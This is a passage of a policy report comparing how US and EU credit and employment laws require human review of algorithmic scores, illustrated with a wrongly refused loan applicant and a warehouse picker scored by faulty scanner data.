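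How an employer presents an AI's recommendation may matter too. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice instead of accepting it automatically.

### Who checks the model

Regulation B requires validation only for scores that use age. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the regulator of national banks extended the idea to other models in a letter called SR 11-7. They asked banks to have each important model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. The board of directors and senior management were responsible for the overall system, although the board could delegate the work. The letter combined an audit duty with responsibility at the top, but it didn't make a named person answerable to the regulator for each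 model, whereas British rules do this for parts of a bank.

The agencies replaced the letter on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to change the model. Banks should still compare predictions with results and validate models they buy. They should also assign clear roles for every stage of a model's life. But the guidance doesn't mention the board of directors, and it says the quality of validation depends on rigour rather than on how the bank organises its staff.

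The new guidance is also less binding. Earlier guidance wasn't law either, but banks treated it much like a requirement because examiners used it. Under the new text, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the agencies plan to ask for information on them, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

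A bank that follows the guidance fully might still not protect the woman with the wrong phone bill. The guidance defines model risk as the danger of bad financial consequences, and a bank loses little by refusing one good customer. It also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, such as the rule that matches debts by surname and initial. A validator could still find the fault while checking the quality of the data used in the score, as the guidance recommends.

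### What a European applicant will be able to demand

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive lets applicants complain to a person. It applies from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Its bans on using health data and social networks are technique bans, like the American ones. Lenders must also document how they assess applicants, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

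The human duty begins when the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then ask the lender for:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to give her own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if an employee approves the score before the refusal goes out. The duty falls on the lender, which can grant the loan, not on a credit agency such as SCHUFA.

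If the lender refuses her because of information in a credit database, it must tell her which database it used, what the search showed and which kinds of data it considered. She might then discover the stranger's phone bill, explain that she never had the contract and ask for a review. But the lender doesn't have to change its decision. The directive also doesn't specify how long a review must take or what the reviewer must know, so a lender could still offer a review in name only.

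As Green pointed out, review on request also depends on people asking for it. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants asks, even a perfect reviewer would correct only a tenth of the wrong refusals.

Applicants in some countries may have to wait for these rights. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains that a directive binds governments to a result but leaves them to write the national law. They had until 20 November 2025 to do so. The European Commission later began proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, all but Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia, for failing to report that they had fully written the directive into national law, according to Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*.

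A country on the list may still have passed a law. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* records that France fully transposed the directive in September 2025, as did Slovakia. Chambers' *Malta's Transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II* reports that Malta's regulator had announced its measures by the deadline. In these cases, the Commission may have been waiting for missing parts or paperwork. Denmark's parliament has passed a law that takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders*, by the software vendor Monthio. The law firm A&L Goodbody reports that Ireland had not published its law by May 2026.

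The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. If her government hasn't passed a law to implement it by November, she can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but she may not be able to make the lender review her case.

### Two views of the loan officer

The American rule on age treats a loan officer's beliefs about applicants as guesses until someone checks them against repayments. The European directive assumes that a score can miss something about an applicant that a person who listens to her may notice. The experiments support the American view when the officer works from the same application as the software, and the European view when he has information the software lacks.

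Some applicants will give a reviewer under the directive a fact to check, while others will offer only a promise to repay. Regulation B requires a lender to keep revalidating a credit score that uses age, but a loan officer can work for thirty years without anyone comparing his decisions with what borrowers repaid. The directive doesn't require that comparison for its reviewers either.

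## How do employment rules divide the work between bans and people?

Credit law mostly governs whether a lender accepts a borrower, while the newest employment laws focus more on how jobs end. California and the European Union both require a person to take part when a decision made by software would end someone's job, and Colorado has passed a law that also covers hiring.

Suppose a warehouse worker has a target of picking 90 items an hour. In a 40-hour week he picks 3,800 items, or 95 an hour. His scanner is offline for eight of those hours, so he works from paper lists and the software doesn't record what he picks. It divides the 3,040 items it did record by the full 40 hours, gives him a score of 76 and recommends dismissal. Whether he keeps his job depends on whether someone checks the paper lists.

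### California's two tiers

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). According to the National Law Review, productivity scores could qualify. But the Act excludes calculators and databases, so a warehouse might argue that its productivity software is exempt because it only divides items by hours.

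The first tier bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The second tier applies when an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output. The employer must then direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

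This lets the case reviewer reject the score but not block the dismissal. The warehouse could still dismiss the picker for another reason, or usually for no stated reason, because most jobs in California are "at will".

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the score or with other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews. If she rechecks the scanner records, she finds 3,040 items in 40 hours and gets 76 an hour again. If she asks the supervisor, she learns that the scanner was broken. The Act seems to allow either check, although a court might decide that records with eight blank hours are obviously incomplete. The Act also doesn't require the reviewer to have any training or a minimum amount of time.

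The Act doesn't define "primarily". An employer might give the score 40 per cent of the weight, the supervisor's opinion 35 and attendance 25. The second tier applies if "primarily" means more than any other factor, but if it means more than half, the employer needs neither a reviewer nor a notice. Employers therefore have a reason to reduce the score's weight on paper, as they do under New York's Local Law 144.

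California partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer knows how much weight it gave the system. But a worker who receives no notice may never suspect that software was involved, in which case nobody will ask the employer for proof.

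Workers who get a notice receive it with the dismissal. In it, the employer must state that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output, and must name a contact for questions. The worker can ask for a description of his own data. If the description shows eight hours without a single item, the picker will see what went wrong. But he has no right under the Act to have the decision reconsidered, and the contact need not be the person who reviewed his case.

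The Act's remedies are modest. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a penalty of $500 per violation, and can ask a court for injunctions and punitive damages. Employees may also be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf, but a critical commentary in The National Law Review points out that they can't recover lost wages or damages for distress.

Suppose proper corroboration takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour. An employer who considers only the $500 penalty would save money by skipping the $120 review if the chance of getting caught is below 24 per cent. Punitive damages and legal fees could make skipping it a costly mistake for a large employer, but prosecutors may not pursue a small one.

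Another Californian law, in force since 2022, could matter more to some warehouse workers. It bars large warehouses from setting quotas that prevent people from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. If a worker picked only 76 items an hour because he took the breaks the law gives him, a reviewer under SB 947 would find the score accurate. The quota law would still protect him because it bans the target itself, whoever decides to dismiss him.

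### What the veto changed

SB 947 is the second attempt, after the legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. The California State Assembly said SB 7 required employers to notify workers before using automated decision systems for most employment decisions other than hiring. The bill also banned systems that infer sensitive information about workers or predict their behaviour.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that the notice rules would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, and that the restrictions on employers were too broad. The first objection has some force, because workers who receive many notices about ordinary scheduling software could learn to ignore the one that matters.

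The new bill replaced advance notice with notice after the decision, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm for employers. At first, the bill still contained a strong technique ban. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, announced a ban on using workers' personal information to predict what they will do.

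The final Act is much narrower. It forbids employers to use a system to both predict and punish the exercise of legal rights, such as joining a union. An employer may still predict who is likely to resign. An inspector must now show that the employer made a prediction and also acted against someone for exercising a right, whereas the prediction alone would have violated the original ban.

The negotiations cut back the duty of human review less than the bans, though they still weakened it. McNerney had promised "independent verification", but the final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score.

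One remaining technique ban prohibits employers from using a system to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability. This prevents a manager from buying software that guesses who is pregnant, but it may also prevent an auditor from estimating employees' race to check whether the productivity score has a disparate impact. The employer would have to ask employees their race instead, which is more accurate if enough of them answer.

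### Colorado closes the exit

Colorado's law covers tools based on their influence on a decision rather than the absence of a person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other matters. It covers a tool that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

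An employer can't avoid Colorado's AI law just by adding a human reviewer. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) says there is "no categorical human-review exception". A score that carried 40 per cent of the weight in a decision would almost certainly count as materially influencing it, whether or not it was the primary factor. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mostly interviews the applicants a tool ranked highest. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking may still have materially influenced the result.

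Businesses asked the state to give more weight to human involvement. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that a decision can match a tool's output without the tool having caused it. That is true, since a manager who watched a worker idle for a month might have dismissed him without a score. Under the state's August draft, as the law firm Seyfarth describes it, if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision agreed with it, the state would presume that the score had mattered unless the employer showed otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the employer, who has the records, but it may also encourage managers to write down independent reasons they never had.

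The employer must tell people that it uses the tool, and can do so by posting a prominent notice. After deciding against someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review".

Colorado requires more of the reviewer than California does. She must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider any available, relevant primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. In the picker's case, the paper lists are primary evidence, so a reviewer who only recalculates the score of 76 breaks the law. The picker can't demand that the employer correct the score, because the Act excludes scores, predictions and opinions from the right to correction. But he can have the missing items added to his record, and any honest recalculation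 would then give 95.

Colorado's review comes after the dismissal, and only if the worker asks for it. The state's October draft gave employers 45 days to complete it, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). If the warehouse also takes the full 30 days to provide its explanation, he could go two and a half months without wages, even if he asks for the review at once. California requires the review before the dismissal, which would be better for him if the reviewer had to look at more than the scanner data.

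Employers must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The rules the state adopted on 19 November limit this exception. An employer that refuses a review must give specific evidence for refusing, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. A warehouse company would struggle to justify refusing a review that takes two hours of a manager's time when someone has lost his job.

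### What Colorado gave up

The Act replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. That law would have required employers and other users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and report discrimination to the state's Attorney General within 90 days. Jones Walker notes that the Act dropped all of these requirements. The state removed most of an audit duty but kept duties to explain and review individual decisions.

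Individual reviews won't reveal a pattern. If the oldest scanners are on the night shift, and most night workers are immigrants, the software will underrate immigrants more often. Each of them could get his own record corrected without anyone counting how many records needed it. Workers can still sue under Colorado's discrimination law, but somebody has to notice the pattern first. The new Act confirms that both the employer and the developer can be liable, in proportion to their fault, and voids contracts that would shift this liability from one to the other.

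Only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. He also can't enforce them yet because of a lawsuit. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Justice Department asked to join on xAI's side. The state agreed to an order, which also covers the replacement law, barring the Attorney General from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

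According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, and may decide not to. Jones Walker describes the order as protecting violations based on when they occur. If so, an employer that unlawfully dismisses the picker in January 2027 may be permanently safe from the Attorney General, even if the state wins. The state has also promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", as quoted in Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, complains that this promise isn't binding and wants a year's delay instead.

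### Europe's rule for app-based work

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers about 43 million people whose work an app organises, such as couriers, drivers and some cleaners. It presumes that they are employees if the company directs and controls their work. It also bans some automated decision techniques and requires a human to make final decisions.

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists uses of data that the directive bans, including monitoring private conversations, tracking workers off duty and predicting whether they will join a union. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, which overlaps with the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. Unlike the Californian Act, the directive bans the act of predicting union membership, so an inspector who finds such a prediction in the software doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

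A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, and if the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker. People who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection is rare, and it addresses the fear that stops many reviewers from disagreeing with a machine.

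The directive doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse employee, because his work doesn't come through a platform. In Europe he would rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on national dismissal law, which in most member states requires the employer to have a valid reason. But if he books his shifts through a staffing app, and the app closes his account because of the 76, the directive applies. A person must make that decision, and the worker must get the reasons in writing. He can answer that his scanner was broken and expect a reply within two weeks.

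The directive doesn't specify what the human decision-maker must examine. A platform could appoint someone to approve 300 deactivations a day, though the Amsterdam court's ruling against Uber suggests that judges would check whether that person really reviewed them. The data bans don't help the picker, because they still allow a platform to count the items he picks during a shift.

The three laws give him different protections.

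| | California | Colorado | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Discipline and dismissal | Hiring, dismissal, pay and important decisions in other fields | Restricting, suspending or ending app-based work, among others |
| When a person must act | Before dismissal, if the employer relies primarily on the output | After dismissal, if the worker asks | Before the decision, and again if the worker asks |
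| Person's role | Case reviewer who can veto the use of the output | Case reviewer who can change the decision | Final decision-maker |
| The picker's best chance | A reviewer who looks beyond the scanner data | Correcting his data and a review of the paper lists | Written reasons and a reply within two weeks |
| Main weakness | "Primarily" is undefined and penalties are small | The state can't enforce it yet | Most countries haven't written it into national law |

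Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) that only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia had done so. Of the other 24, about half were debating a law and eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444, 2026), a Hungarian report, states that Lithuania also met the deadline and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law.

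Countries that implement the directive late could also pass worse laws. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute calls the delay unsurprising in countries with recent or coming elections. But she sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as cover for weakening labour law in other sectors. Meanwhile, a picker deactivated by his app can invoke the new rules in Milan but probably not yet in Berlin.

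### Managers who overruled a job test

None of these laws has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effects. The best evidence on human discretion at work concerns hiring, where some employers introduced tests and let managers ignore them.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating and made the final decision. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer, which mattered because staff turnover was high and training was expensive.

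The researchers then counted the exceptions managers made, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same group went without an offer. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, which suggests that they mostly weren't acting on something the test had missed. Green applicants who were passed over and hired later also stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them.

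Nobody assigned discretion at random, so part of the pattern could have another cause. Some green applicants may have taken another job before the manager could hire them, which would look like an exception in the data. Length of stay is also a narrow measure of a good employee, although the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised productivity at the firms where they could measure it. They found that managers' overrides did more harm than good on average, but some managers may have had good judgement.

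A randomised trial suggests that this isn't limited to low-skilled work. In Cowgill's (2020) *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, software chose some of the applicants whom a technology company interviewed for engineering jobs. Those applicants were about 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those chosen by recruiters. The interviewers made the final decisions and didn't know whether software or a recruiter had chosen each candidate.

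The effect of AI advice on gender bias in hiring depends on whether the recruiter or the AI tool is more biased. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, asked evaluators to rate real applicants for a technology job. Evaluators who knew the applicants' gender rated women lower than men, but this gap disappeared when they also saw scores from an AI tool. In the European Commission's experiment, by contrast, a biased model led professionals to discriminate against women. A law that only requires a recruiter to make the final decision would allow both results.

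### A person at the exit but not at the door

SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. The evidence gives this choice some support, because people correct machines best when they have information the machine lacks. A supervisor has watched the picker for months and can find the paper lists, while a recruiter usually has the same résumé as the software and a minute to read it.

Human review is also more practical for dismissals than for rejected applications, because there are fewer of them. Suppose a company's software rejects 18,000 of 20,000 applications in a year, and the company dismisses 20 people because of low scores. Spending 15 minutes checking each rejection would take 4,500 hours, while spending two hours on each dismissal would take 40.

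Mistakes are also harder to correct when they are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of the rejections and 20 per cent of the dismissals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30 per cent of the mistakes in each group. To reduce errors in each group, she must overturn fewer than 0.6 per cent of the correct rejections and fewer than 7.5 per cent of the correct dismissals.

But leaving out hiring excludes most of the people affected. In this example, the software wrongly rejects 360 applicants and wrongly dismisses four employees. If the 360 would have had the same 5 per cent chance of a job as those who passed, they have lost 18 jobs between them. Losing a job is usually worse than missing out on one, but SB 947 could at best prevent the four wrongful dismissals.

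Lawmakers also cannot assume that people are already protecting applicants, as the ICO's study of British employers and their "decision support" tools showed. An employer that believes its software only supports decisions won't tell applicants that the software rejected them or offer them a way to contest the rejection.

The ICO's earlier audits of companies that sell such tools, published in November 2024, found problems that a recruiter would be unlikely to catch. Some tools let employers filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. SB 947's ban on inferring protected status wouldn't clearly stop this, because it refers to employees, not applicants. The remedy is to inspect the software or forbid the feature, because a recruiter sees only the applicants left after filtering.

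Colorado's approach to hiring takes less staff time than checking every rejection, because applicants have to ask for a review. If 5 per cent of the 18,000 asked for one, the reviews would take the company 225 hours. A review could correct a wrong employment date, but the job-test evidence gives little reason to expect it to improve predictions of who will do well.

California regulates hiring software through its privacy rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But an employer can avoid those rules, including the duty to notify applicants, if a recruiter's part in the decision passes California's test of human involvement. Passing that test means giving the recruiter the kind of discretion that made hiring worse at the 15 firms. Colorado gives employers no such reason to add discretion, because its Act covers a tool that materially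 influences the result no matter who makes the final choice.
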